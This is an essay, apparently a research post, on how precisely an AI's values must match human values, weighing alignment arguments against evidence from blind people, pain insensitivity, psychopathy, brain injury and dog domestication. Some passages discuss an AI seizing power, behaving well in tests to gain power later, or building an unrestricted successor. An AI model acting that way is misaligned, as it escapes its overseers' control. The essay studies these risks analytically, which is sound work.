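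However, they compare futures with the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and a future can fall far short of that and still be wonderful for everyone in it. One of their examples has a hundred billion happy, free people living on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. On some moral views, this future wastes nearly all the value it could have had, because it leaves billions of galaxies empty. Most people worried about AI would be delighted with it. A designer who wants to avoid disaster can therefore accept a much larger ε than one who wants the best possible future.

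### Kindness and its details

Kindness, at least, may be easy to instil. In 2022 Nate Soares described a hope he had heard from several people, including supporters of shard theory. A young mind that grows up among others and gains by treating them well might often come to care about them for their own sake. After all, sociopathy has not taken over the human population, presumably because people are good at spotting those who don't really care about them.

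Soares thought this was wrong. Kindness spread because it helped our ancestors have more children, probably by making them better allies, but other traits could have served the same purpose. A creature might build up a reputation for honesty or let its allies inspect its thoughts. Even creatures that adopt one another's goals could differ in how far they adopt them, how patient they are, and what they count as cheating. Power corrupts people in fairly familiar ways, but an AI's version of kindness might break down under some other kind of power that nobody had known to guard against. And if empathy did begin with people using their own brains as templates for other people's, an AI built differently might never develop it.

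Soares expected further trouble once an AI started to reflect on its own values. Suppose it is kind only when it can see a smiling person through its camera. It might notice the inconsistency and extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might drop the kindness altogether. It might also decide that game theory works just as well as kindness for dealing with others. He pointed out that small doubts can have large effects in people too. Someone may greatly enjoy sneering at a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and eventually stop because of that unease.

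The formula V = f(L, R, E) leaves out reflection. If g stands for reflection, a powerful system ends up acting on g(V), and evidence that f is insensitive isn't evidence that g is. Two systems might be one unit apart after training and twenty units apart after reflecting. Reflection could also bring them together, and it can improve values, as when the person who stops sneering becomes kinder. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values on reflection. He thinks the way AIs reflect is important enough to discuss separately, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Soares shows that good values after training may not be enough, but we can't tell from his examples how often reflection would spoil them.

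### The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time may not be 95 per cent nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way. They repeat the example of a superintelligence that lacks only a taste for novelty, but they don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right would almost certainly be able to stop the AI from acting before they had finished.

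Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire a tangle of strange drives, a few of which might look human. One might be a weak preference for free people getting what they want. They doubt that this would go well, even though devoting just a billionth of the universe to it would give people an enormous amount of room, because the AI's other preferences would interfere. Many people who want to preserve nature would still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly edit them to suit itself. The AI might also misunderstand what the preference means. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever.

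Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't lean heavily on his old thesis, because current methods are too poor to produce such a near miss. He expects a system to learn some human values roughly right in training, but he expects the outcomes that best satisfy those learned values to be nothing like what its makers had in mind. In the example of friendship and discovery, the system would learn a kind of "friendship" that machines can mass-produce without any friends. Its values would have the right number of components, and perhaps the right weights, but it would still produce something worthless.

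This makes the quality of the learned concepts crucial. AI companies train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing, which ought to help. In another supplement, on AIs trained on human data, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it helps, but not much. They compare it to hoping that monkeys at typewriters will produce just the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, instead of all of Shakespeare. The odds are astronomically better but still hopeless. But the comparison is circular, because monkeys type at random and training on human text is far from random. Researchers can use experiments to investigate how closely an AI's motives follow the concepts it has learned.

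Yudkowsky and Soares think that designers could, in principle, avoid listing every human value with its exact weight by building an AI that wants to do what people mean and learns the details from them. But they believe this is far beyond today's methods, especially for companies in a race. Their pessimism therefore depends more on how far they expect an AI's values to be from what its designers intended than on a need for those values to be perfect.

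### Bargaining with a near copy

Turner's thought experiment about spiders and rabbits came from an exchange with Joe Collman, another alignment researcher. Collman wasn't convinced by the argument that the process which had produced human values once could do so again. He wrote that a gun that has fired one bullet can fire a second, but he wouldn't expect the second to hit the first.

Collman worried that many different sets of values would do equally well under human conditions. If history ran again, it might produce people who behaved much as we do, but whose ideal world would be nearly worthless to us. Ordinary behaviour would not reveal the difference, because nobody has the power to pursue one set of values to the limit. People also shape the surroundings they and their children learn in, so a small initial difference could keep growing. He considered testing this by running a simple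 simulated evolution twice and asking how much the creatures from one run would approve of the other's world, but he couldn't see how to get a meaningful answer.

Turner replied that the process didn't seem that fragile to him. He had long been uneasy with the picture of human values as one very complicated formula that designers must copy exactly. On Pope's theory, human values are more like a bargain among many fairly simple circuits in the brain, and the result stays acceptable when some circuits gain or lose bargaining strength. This is why he expected that you and a version of you with the swapped rewards could divide the galaxy between you.

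Suppose the rabbit-lover cares only about rabbits and gets half the galaxy in a bargain. She achieves half of her maximum value if value grows linearly with her share, and about 71 per cent if it grows with the square root of her share. Without a bargain, she might get nothing. Turner is right that a large difference in tastes needn't be a disaster for either side.

But the bargain works because the other version of you is like you in every other way. She keeps promises, and presumably cares what happens to you. She also has about as much power as you do, which gives her a reason to bargain even if she doesn't care. A superintelligent AI might have neither reason. Turner's example is good evidence that some errors in how values are weighted are tolerable, but it doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care at all about the people it bargains with.

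Collman's other objection makes this more pressing. He expected that if a process like ours trained a population of AIs, they would learn to care about one another, not about humans. Children learn kindness among the humans they end up being kind to. AIs that learned it among other AIs might have every component of human kindness but apply it to the wrong group. Collman thought that people might then live as pets, if they were very lucky.

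Turner answered that he and Pope wanted to find a theory of how human values form, not to rerun evolution and hope for the best. Designers could use the theory to decide which parts of the process to copy, and so choose whom the AI learned to care about. Turner admitted that this left open how anyone would know whether the theory was correct.

### Whether other people would be dangerous too

Humans also differ slightly in their values, and if every slight difference were disastrous, we should be frightened of one another. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, uses this point against the usual theoretical argument for fragility. According to that argument, two slightly different sets of values agree about most ordinary choices, but a powerful optimiser searches far beyond ordinary choices and eventually finds something that scores extremely well on one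 set and no better than a random arrangement of matter on the other. The same reasoning would apply to two friends, or to one person at twenty and at fifty.

Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a refutation, because AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from one another, and perhaps we should worry more about giving any one person unlimited power. He also notes that some values are not fragile in this way. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips, and someone who cares about what others want will leave room for what they want. Soares and Turner disagree about how precisely an AI would have to get that second kind of value right.

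Steven Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if humans can bring about a good future, then AIs that are sufficiently like humans, with good social motives, probably can too. If humans can't, we are in trouble whatever AI developers do. So an AI's values need not be better than those of decent people, although Byrnes considers writing the code that would produce such values an unsolved problem.

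In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves too much, because it also applies to our descendants. Selection and culture will change them in ways we can't predict, and they will be far more powerful than we are. By the same reasoning, they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker. Some people had told Hanson that AI is different because it changes faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He replied that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

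A commenter answered with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a working engine, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin it, but an engineer who knows what the engine is for can alter it safely. Similarly, people who value joy can deliberately raise or build others who value it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a related point that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because people set out to build them. Even if value is fragile, that means only that a small share of possible value systems would be good. Whether designers will produce one of these also depends on how precisely they can shape a system's values and whether they can correct their mistakes.

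### Rules about actions

Carlsmith would aim for an AI that can be safe without having exactly the right values. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI must have exactly the right long-term goals if it is going to pursue them with unlimited power. He calls such a system a sovereign AI and thinks nobody should be trying to build one. He would rather have a corrigible AI, which follows instructions, accepts correction and refuses opportunities to seize power. Its safety would rest mainly on rules about its own actions. For example, an AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell a lie even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

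Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers can recognise new photographs of cats well enough even though their concept of a cat differs slightly from ours. That difference would matter far more if the task were to produce the most cat-like image possible. Carlsmith thinks following a rule is more like recognising a cat, since the AI only has to notice that an action breaks the rule. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules lead an AI to seize power.

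This would help if it worked, because designers could then accept larger errors in an AI's values. But companies also want AIs that pursue results over months or years, and Carlsmith recognises that such goals will create pressure to break the rules. An AI determined to make money but unwilling to lie may look for a way to take control without lying. An AI that gives the rule too little weight will break it when the gain is large enough, while one that gives it too much may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also worries that an AI might behave well in tests only to gain power later. He was about to join Anthropic, a leading AI company, when he published the essay, but he still called it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in AIs smarter than people.

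Some readers were less hopeful. One argued that a strong planner would treat such rules as external constraints and find ways around them, and that people keep to their principles partly because they care about what kind of person they are. This reader preferred to give the AI the main goal of keeping its human overseers in control, so that its planning would support the rules. An AI with roughly this goal might even try to correct its own errors. Another reader noted that developers are already building agents to act for people over long periods, which makes long-term goals harder to avoid.

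A set of rules can have missing components too. An AI might have firm rules against lying, stealing and resisting shutdown but none against building a second AI without those rules. Carlsmith lists this as one thing that could go wrong, though he hopes that designers who can prevent the other misbehaviour could also prevent this. A slightly inaccurate rule against building such an AI might be good enough, but having no rule against it could make all the others useless.

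## People who grow up without sight or without pain

Pope's main evidence that human values tolerate large disturbances comes from people born blind. The argument relies on three claims: that these people don't receive any inborn rewards that depend on sight, that their visual cortex takes on other functions, and that humans had little chance to evolve a way to compensate.

### The rewards that blind children miss

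*Blindness and Human Brain Plasticity* (Fine and Park, 2018), a review of research on how the brain adapts, defines congenital blindness as the loss of visual information at birth or within the first month. Many people with the condition can still tell whether the lights are on, about as well as a sighted person with closed eyes, but that is not enough to make out a face. If genes supply a reward for the sight of a smile or of a puppy's big eyes, a child born blind never gets it.

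Pope's claim about missing rewards is therefore almost certainly true, but we don't know how much is missing, because researchers have not measured what share of a sighted baby's social rewards comes through the eyes. A blind baby still enjoys being held and fed, and hears her mother's voice. A blind toddler who strokes a dog feels the same soft, warm fur as a sighted one, and according to shard theory, that feeling starts a fondness for dogs.

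Some preferences that seem to depend on sight can develop without it. Many men find women more attractive when their waists are narrow compared with their hips. In 2010 the psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues tested this preference in 19 men blind from birth. The men felt two mannequins, one with a waist 70 per cent as wide as its hips and the other 84 per cent, and rated how attractive each was. On average they preferred the narrower waist, as sighted men did, though less strongly.

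This result fits Pope's view if we measure values coarsely, because the preference survived, though a finer measure would show that it was weaker. We can't tell from this result where the preference came from. It might be a genetic preference that touch can satisfy, or the men might have picked it up from what other people say about women's bodies.

### New uses for the visual cortex

Fine and Park estimate that early blindness changes how more than a quarter of the cortex works. Regions at the back of the brain that would have processed images respond instead to braille, speech, arithmetic and words held in memory. This activity seems useful, because magnetic pulses that disrupt these regions make blind people worse at some tasks involving touch or hearing.

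Pope was right that the visual cortex takes on other work, but its wiring changes much less than its function. Fine and Park call the changes in its anatomy "surprisingly subtle". The optic nerve and the pathway that carries its signals to the cortex shrink, but the connections between the visual cortex and the rest of the cortex largely survive. In sighted people, each point in the first visual area connects to matching points in the next areas, which preserves a map of what the eye sees. This arrangement forms about 200 days into pregnancy, and brain scans show signs of it even in people whose eyes never developed. Fine and Park also report that the visual cortex is about 8 per cent thicker than usual in people who lost their sight early and about 18 per cent thicker in people born without eyes.

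Some regions may even perform their usual function using a different sense. The area that tracks moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds in blind people, and the area that recognises printed words responds to braille. Fine and Park advise some caution, because scientists have mostly looked for such similarities, and the match between regions is less clear when the results of many studies are plotted together. The primary visual cortex is the most puzzling region, since it responds to many different tasks.

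The new uses are partly shared among blind people, though. A press summary, the Society for Neuroscience's *How the Brain Repurposes Unused Regions* (2019), describes an experiment in which Loiotile and colleagues played audio clips from films to blind people and to blindfolded sighted people. In 65 per cent of the regions of the visual cortex, activity was similar from one blind listener to the next. The similarity faded when the researchers shuffled the sentences or played the track backwards, so these regions were probably helping to follow the story. But according to Georgetown University's *A Brain Fingerprint* (2024), the first visual area in people born blind also develops a pattern of connections that is unique to each person.

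Pope counted blindness as a disturbance to the learning process, L in the formula V = f(L, R, E). But if the cortex follows the same learning rules and receives sounds instead of images, we should expect it to become good at handling sounds. Similarly, an engineer who trains a network on recordings instead of photographs gets a very different network without changing the learning rule. Blindness shows that people can acquire ordinary values when much of their cortex learns different things, but it is a weaker test of what would happen if the learning rules themselves were different.

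The chemistry of the visual cortex is a partial exception, because blindness may alter part of the learning process itself there. Adults who went blind early have less GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons, in their visual cortex. In young animals, a normal shift towards quieter neurons helps to end the period when the cortex learns most easily, and a lack of visual experience delays or prevents that shift. Fine and Park say it is still unknown whether the visual cortex of blind adults remains more changeable as a result.

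Pope's claim about evolution is the hardest to check. One common cause of blindness from birth is retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born too early. Before modern medicine, most of these babies would have died, so there was little chance for adaptations to their blindness to evolve. But the flexibility that allows the visual cortex to process braille need not have evolved for blind people. Fine and Park point out that sighted children also learn reading, chess and algebra, which are far from anything evolution selected for. Such general flexibility could be the kind of broad safeguard, or canalisation, that Pope needs to rule out.

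### Turner's argument about a person detector

Turner instead used blindness to defend his claim that genes can't detect a learned concept, such as that of a person. He considered whether genes could get around this obstacle if everyone's cortex always learned to detect edges in one place, shapes in another and people in a third. Genes could then build a circuit that checks the third place and triggers a reward whenever the concept of a person becomes active.

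Turner answered that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else in the brain. A circuit that read from the usual place would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. They evidently do care about others, so the circuit either contributes little or, as Turner thought, doesn't exist.

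This argument assumes that blindness changes the concept, but Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of theory of mind*, had already found evidence that something closely related stays the same. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In sighted adults it relies on a consistent group of brain regions, including an area on each side of the head where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Bedny and colleagues scanned adults who had been blind from birth and found activity in the same regions, which responded more to passages about beliefs than to passages about bodily sensations or about other kinds of representation. Blind and sighted people also showed similar activity when they reasoned about what someone else had seen. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about Seeing*, later reported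 that in both groups these regions encode how a person came to know something.

Turner could reply that a brain scan is too coarse to settle the matter. Each point in the image averages the activity of many neurons, whereas a circuit built by genes has to connect to particular cells. The concept of a belief is also different from the concept of a person. These are fair points, and his wider thesis doesn't depend on the case of blindness. But we can no longer infer from the changes in the visual cortex that the concept of a person has moved. One reader of Turner's essay made much the same objection, saying that nobody knows how the brain's physical layout corresponds to the computations it performs.

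Bedny and colleagues concluded that how these regions develop depends on innate factors and on experience that the brain represents abstractly, whichever sense it came through. When the results came out, MIT News reported that genes might fix the regions' organisation in advance, or that it might depend on other experience, such as language.

The finding is also a problem for Pope's argument. Blindness changes a quarter of the cortex, but it seems to leave the regions people use to think about one another mostly unchanged. If those regions matter for learning to care about others, blindness disturbs that learning much less than the overall change to the cortex suggests.

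### Learning about other minds without seeing faces

Sight could help a child understand people. She might see her father frown as he opens an empty cupboard and realise that he expected to find biscuits. She can also follow his gaze to a dog across the street, so that both of them know they are looking at the same thing. The review *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* explains that this shared attention usually depends on vision and that some psychologists consider it a foundation of theory of mind.

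Several experiments suggest that blind children take longer to learn to reason about what other people believe. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) describes a study by Brambring and Asbrock of 45 blind and 37 sighted children. In one task, the child heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending and was asked what an absent friend would expect to hear. Sighted children reliably passed tests of this kind at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7.

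Richardson and colleagues scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children and teenagers while they listened to stories. The blind children's brains responded in the same general pattern, but more weakly. In a separate test, 12 blind and 21 sighted children aged four to eleven answered 51 questions about short stories, and the blind children did slightly worse. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, found a similar gap in children aged seven to ten. The 23 totally blind children understood false beliefs less well than the 60 sighted children, and the 33 with some remaining vision came in between. The size of the gap depended partly on the children's verbal ability.

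Other researchers have found no delay. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports that children with various visual impairments did well on suitable verbal tasks, although many of them were old enough to have caught up. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that delays mainly affect children whose blindness has a neural cause, while children with damage only to their eyes do as well as sighted children. This distinction can't easily explain the results of Richardson and colleagues, since all their blind participants had a disorder of the eye or optic nerve and none had a known cognitive disability. But only 12 blind children took the story test, so a small difference is not strong evidence of a delay.

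Any delay in blind children seems to be temporary, because blind adults perform much like sighted adults. Social understanding is much more sensitive to the loss of language than to the loss of sight, and the harm lasts longer. Richardson and colleagues note that deaf children born to parents who can't sign develop theory of mind late, even on tests without language, while deaf children who sign from birth don't. Deaf adults without access to a sign language still perform differently, and they improve as they gain more access.

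Language probably also explains how blind people learn about things they can't perceive. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) summarises research at Johns Hopkins University that compared blind and sighted people. The researchers disagreed with the philosopher John Locke, who thought that someone born blind could never truly understand colour. They found that people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, said that conversation conveys this deeper understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts about what colour things are.

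People can understand why others value something without valuing it themselves. A woman born blind may know exactly why her sister would pay extra for a flat with a view and still prefer the cheaper flat for herself.

### How much we know about blind people's values

Most of this research is about what blind people understand, and a person can understand others well without caring about them. Far fewer studies directly examine what people born blind value or how they judge right and wrong. Richardson and colleagues used a story test that comes close, because it included questions about lying and about who deserved blame. But they combined the results with those from questions about beliefs and desires into one overall score, so we can't tell from that score whether the children's moral judgements differed.

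Pope's premise that blind people have ordinary human values therefore rests mainly on everyday contact with them, which is still good evidence for a rough version of the claim. Blind people raise children, look after ailing parents and fall out with friends over broken promises. If they generally cared much less about others than sighted people do, their families and teachers would have noticed.

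Knowing blind people in everyday life is less useful for judging fine differences. Researchers who look for small differences in blind people's concepts do find them. When 21 adults born blind and 22 sighted adults judged how similar animals such as a sparrow and a finch were, the two groups' answers partly differed. Their values might differ to a similar degree without anyone noticing. To find out, researchers could ask blind and sighted people from similar backgrounds to rank the same outcomes, then check whether a blind and a sighted person disagree more often than two sighted people do.

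### People who have never felt pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare condition in which people can feel touch but injuries don't hurt. Children with it may bite their tongues badly or walk on a broken ankle. A toddler with the condition who is nipped by a dog gets no punishing signal and has to learn caution some other way, perhaps from her parents' alarm. This condition is closer than blindness to the kind of case Pope needs, because pain is one of the most basic signals that shape behaviour.

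*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, a 2006 paper by the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, compared 12 people who had never felt pain with healthy volunteers. The patients were about as good as the volunteers at judging how much a situation would hurt when it was described in words, and at recognising pain in people's faces. But when they watched videos of people getting hurt, with no visible or audible reaction from the victim, they gave lower and more variable ratings of the pain than the volunteers did and felt less distress.

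Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater. Danziger and colleagues found no such relationship among the healthy volunteers. Their explanation was that people who have never felt pain must rely more on general empathy when someone else is hurt, because they have no experience of pain to draw on.

We can illustrate this with a simple model and invented numbers. Suppose a person's response to someone else's injury is the larger of two quantities, p from their own experience of pain and e from general empathy:

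response = max(p, e)

If three people have empathy of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and p is 0.9 for all of them, their responses are all 0.9 and empathy seems to make no difference. If none of them has ever felt pain, p is zero and their responses are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Removing one source has made the result much more sensitive to the other. Twelve patients are too few to show that the mind works this way, but the pattern suggests a danger in testing one change at a time. An AI designer might remove one reward, see little effect, and conclude that the remaining rewards don't need much care either, when the removal has made them more important.

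In a second study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger and colleagues scanned patients' brains as they looked at pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to one's own pain and to other people's, responded normally. Empathy scores predicted activity in other regions along the brain's midline in the patients but not in the healthy volunteers. So brain responses to other people's pain can develop in someone who has never felt any, although these responses don't show how willing the patients were to help.

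These patients also keep most of the machinery behind pain. In one well-understood genetic form of the condition, the nerves that detect injury can't send their signals properly. The patients lose one source of punishment, but they can still feel grief, fear and loneliness, and can still enjoy other people's company.

### Losing an input and losing a drive

A drive, in this context, is an inborn tendency to find something rewarding or unpleasant, such as being with other people. The senses supply the inputs that set it off. If the contributions of the senses simply add up, the reward a child gets from company is:

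reward = d × (sight + touch + voice)

Here d is the strength of the drive, and the terms in brackets are what each sense contributes when someone friendly is nearby. Suppose d is 1, touch contributes 0.4, and sight and voice contribute 0.3 each. A sighted child gets a reward of 1 and a blind child gets 0.7. The blind child may make up the difference by spending more time talking to people or sitting close to them. But if d is zero, the reward is zero however well the child can see, and more time with people won't raise it.

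Blindness changes the information that a drive responds to. Insensitivity to pain does something similar to a different drive, by cutting off the signals that injuries normally send. Neither condition removes the pleasure of company, the comfort of touch or the wish for approval, so it is less surprising that people with either condition come to care about others.

The surrounding culture stays the same too, and researchers take care to compare children with similar social experiences. Richardson and colleagues left one blind child out of their analysis because they suspected the child had unusual early social experience in a group home. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of sight, but it means their results describe blind children with fairly ordinary social lives.

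Blindness is good evidence that people can learn to care about others without sight. Being unable to see doesn't by itself prevent an AI system from acquiring similar values. But a developer who includes nothing like the reward for company has set d to zero, and we can't learn from blind people what happens then, because they still have that drive.

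## People and animals whose reward circuitry differs

A blind child can enjoy company as much as anyone else. Signer objected to Pope that nearly all humans share such drives, so we can't learn from human values what would happen without them. But some people and animals have unusual drives because of their genes, an injury or a drug. These cases are a more direct test of how much values depend on R, the reward circuitry, although most of them also change something else.

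### Children who show little guilt or empathy

Adults with psychopathy are callous and manipulative and feel little remorse. Psychologists avoid the label for children, but they recognise callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and limited empathy, as a warning sign. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, point out that these traits are not fixed in childhood and that nobody can be sure how a particular child will turn out.

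Callous-unemotional traits are probably related to reward. According to Viding (2010), antisocial children who have them respond weakly to punishment and are bad at recognising distress in others. *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* (Broussard, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which the traits develop from low fear and a weak desire for social bonds. Suppose a boy snatches a toy and the other child cries. If the boy is fearless, his father's anger hardly bothers him, and if he cares little for company, he has less to gain by making up. He therefore learns less from this than most children would. However, the model is based on temperament, and nobody has measured the reward circuitry it implies.

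In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and colleagues tested whether genes influence callous-unemotional traits. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers picked out 612 children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above the average for these traits, roughly the top tenth, and checked how their twins had scored. If genes matter, the identical twins of these children should resemble them more closely than the fraternal twins do. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, in its review of such studies, gives the resulting heritability estimate as 67 per cent, which means that genetic differences accounted statistically for about two thirds of the gap between these children and the average child.

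To calculate sensitivity, we would need to know how much the children differ in their values and in their reward circuitry. The twin study gives us some idea of the difference in values but no information about the difference in circuitry. The genetic differences might change the circuitry drastically, or they might change it only slightly and still have a large effect on the child. Researchers can't yet trace how particular genes affect the circuitry. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth*, a systematic review, cites Viding and McCrory's conclusion that nobody had identified a gene for psychopathy.

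Even so, psychopathy is a problem for the low-sensitivity argument, and Bushnaq was right to treat sociopathy as an exception. If human brains occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, then a brain can lose nearly all concern for others and still be in that region. An AI developer who roughly copied the human design could easily introduce a bigger difference than the one between a callous child's brain and a kind child's.

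Upbringing can make up for some of the genetic risk. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins between the ages of 7 and 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5 per cent of the variation in the children's initial level of callous-unemotional traits, but only 43.6 per cent of the variation in how those traits changed afterwards.

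Adoption studies are a better way to separate genes from upbringing. The Early Growth and Development Study follows 561 American children who moved to their adoptive families at a median age of two days. Researchers asked the biological mothers about their antisocial behaviour, including serious crimes. When the children were 18 months old, they filmed many of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute tidying task and counted how often the mothers said things like "good job". When the children were 27 months old, the adoptive mothers reported how callously the children behaved.

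Children whose biological mothers had behaved more antisocially were slightly more callous, even though those mothers had not raised them. But the strength of this link depended on how much the adoptive mother praised the child. When she gave little praise, each standard deviation of severe antisocial behaviour in the biological mother went with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in the child's callousness, compared with 0.01 when she gave a lot.

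This means that how sensitive values are to R depends on E, the environment. That is encouraging for AI developers, since good training experiences might make up for badly chosen rewards. But the evidence comes from three minutes of filming and from toddlers, few of whom had serious problems. The adoptive families were also much richer than average, and the mothers who praised their children may have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured.

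Warmth may also help with some deficits more than others. In a further analysis of adopted children, fearlessness and low interest in other people in the biological mother each predicted callousness in the child. Positive parenting weakened the link with fearlessness, but the researchers reported no such protection for low interest in others. A loving home should help a child whose drive for company is weak, but not one who has no such drive.

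Parents continue to matter later in childhood. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* reports that identical twins whose parents treated them differently also tended to differ in callousness, although in adolescence the link with warmth was weaker than the link with harshness. Genetic differences can't explain this because identical twins share their genes, but a callous teenager may also provoke harsher treatment.

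### Damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, helps people connect what they are thinking about with emotional reactions, such as dread at the prospect of punishment. Adults who injure it often treat others badly and make terrible decisions, but they can still explain what would have been right.

In 1999 Anderson, Bechara and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour. They paid little attention to the future consequences of their decisions, their bodies didn't react normally to the threat of punishment, and attempts to change their behaviour failed. Both had grown up in stable homes, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. Unlike people injured as adults, they also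 reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. The researchers concluded that the damage had disrupted the learning of moral rules and caused a syndrome resembling psychopathy.

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, compared patients injured during development with patients injured as adults. They asked whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule for one's own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such actions as often as healthy people did, while those injured early accepted more of them, as did people with psychopathy. Early damage therefore seems to interfere with acquiring concern for others, while later damage leaves moral judgement largely intact.

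*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier brain damage led to milder problems with thinking but worse problems with social and moral reasoning. A young brain can reorganise itself after an injury, as the visual cortex does in people born blind, but this didn't give Anderson's patients normal moral development.

The damage affects a much smaller part of the cortex than blindness does, but it can leave someone intelligent and largely indifferent to others. This counts against inferring from blindness that the details of the brain don't matter.

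However, Byrnes considers the prefrontal cortex part of the brain's learning system, so these patients don't clearly show what happens when reward circuitry changes. They may have had all the usual inborn drives but been unable to connect them with ideas such as a promise or another person's property. If so, even perfectly chosen rewards are not enough, because the learner must also be able to connect those rewards with its concepts.

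The evidence is also thin. Two patients can show that a serious moral impairment is possible, but not how common it is. Infants rarely suffer such damage and survive it with their intelligence intact, and the ones doctors study are often those who later got into trouble. A person with similar damage and a quiet life might never see a neurologist. Researchers' conclusions about moral judgement after brain injury depend heavily on the kind of test they use.

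### Unusually friendly people and dogs

A change in a drive can also make people more sociable. People with Williams syndrome are missing a short stretch of about 27 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. They are often extremely friendly, and many eagerly approach strangers, gaze at their faces and worry when someone seems upset. A parent may have trouble teaching a child with the syndrome not to hug people at the bus stop.

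Those genes make up little more than a tenth of 1 per cent of the human total, but losing them may change the circuitry a great deal, so the syndrome may not be a case of a small change with a large effect. The syndrome also causes learning difficulties, anxiety and heart problems, and some of the friendliness may come from difficulty in judging whom to trust or in holding back an impulse. Researchers can't separate these explanations just by watching how readily someone approaches a stranger.

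Williams syndrome fits Turner's expectation that altering a drive mostly alters the values connected with it. People with the syndrome love their families, enjoy music and want others to like them. Their values are recognisable, although they value company more than most people do. If AI systems responded like this, a designer who made one good reward too strong would get a system with exaggerated values rather than alien ones.

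Dogs are a related case, because people have bred them from wolves over thousands of years. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (Hannah Salomons and colleagues, 2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had far more human contact. People fed them by hand and slept beside them from soon after birth, while most of the dogs lived with their mothers and littermates.

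The dog puppies were still about 30 times as likely as the wolf puppies to approach a stranger. They were also better at following a pointing finger to hidden food. Seventeen of 31 dog puppies did so reliably, but none of 26 wolf puppies did better than chance. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the wolves weren't simply less intelligent or slower to develop.

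The wolves had more human contact than the dogs, so upbringing can't explain why the dogs were friendlier. Even a great deal of affectionate experience doesn't seem to make up for whatever inborn difference separates the two animals. This result is less hopeful than the one for praise and callousness in adopted toddlers, perhaps because dogs and wolves differ far more than two children do.

Nobody knows how much of this difference is due to reward. Wolf puppies also become afraid of new things earlier than dogs do, and a frightened puppy has little chance to discover that strangers are pleasant. In 2017, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues linked sociability in dogs to changes in genes within the stretch of DNA that people with Williams syndrome lack. They tested few animals, but the finding suggests that dogs' friendliness depends partly on a fairly specific genetic change. The experiments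 with puppies also measured only their approach to people, which is very different from caring about them.

### Drugs that imitate dopamine

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical that carries some of the brain's reward signals. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. The drugs relieve stiffness and slowness, but some patients who had never had a problem with money begin to gamble away their savings.

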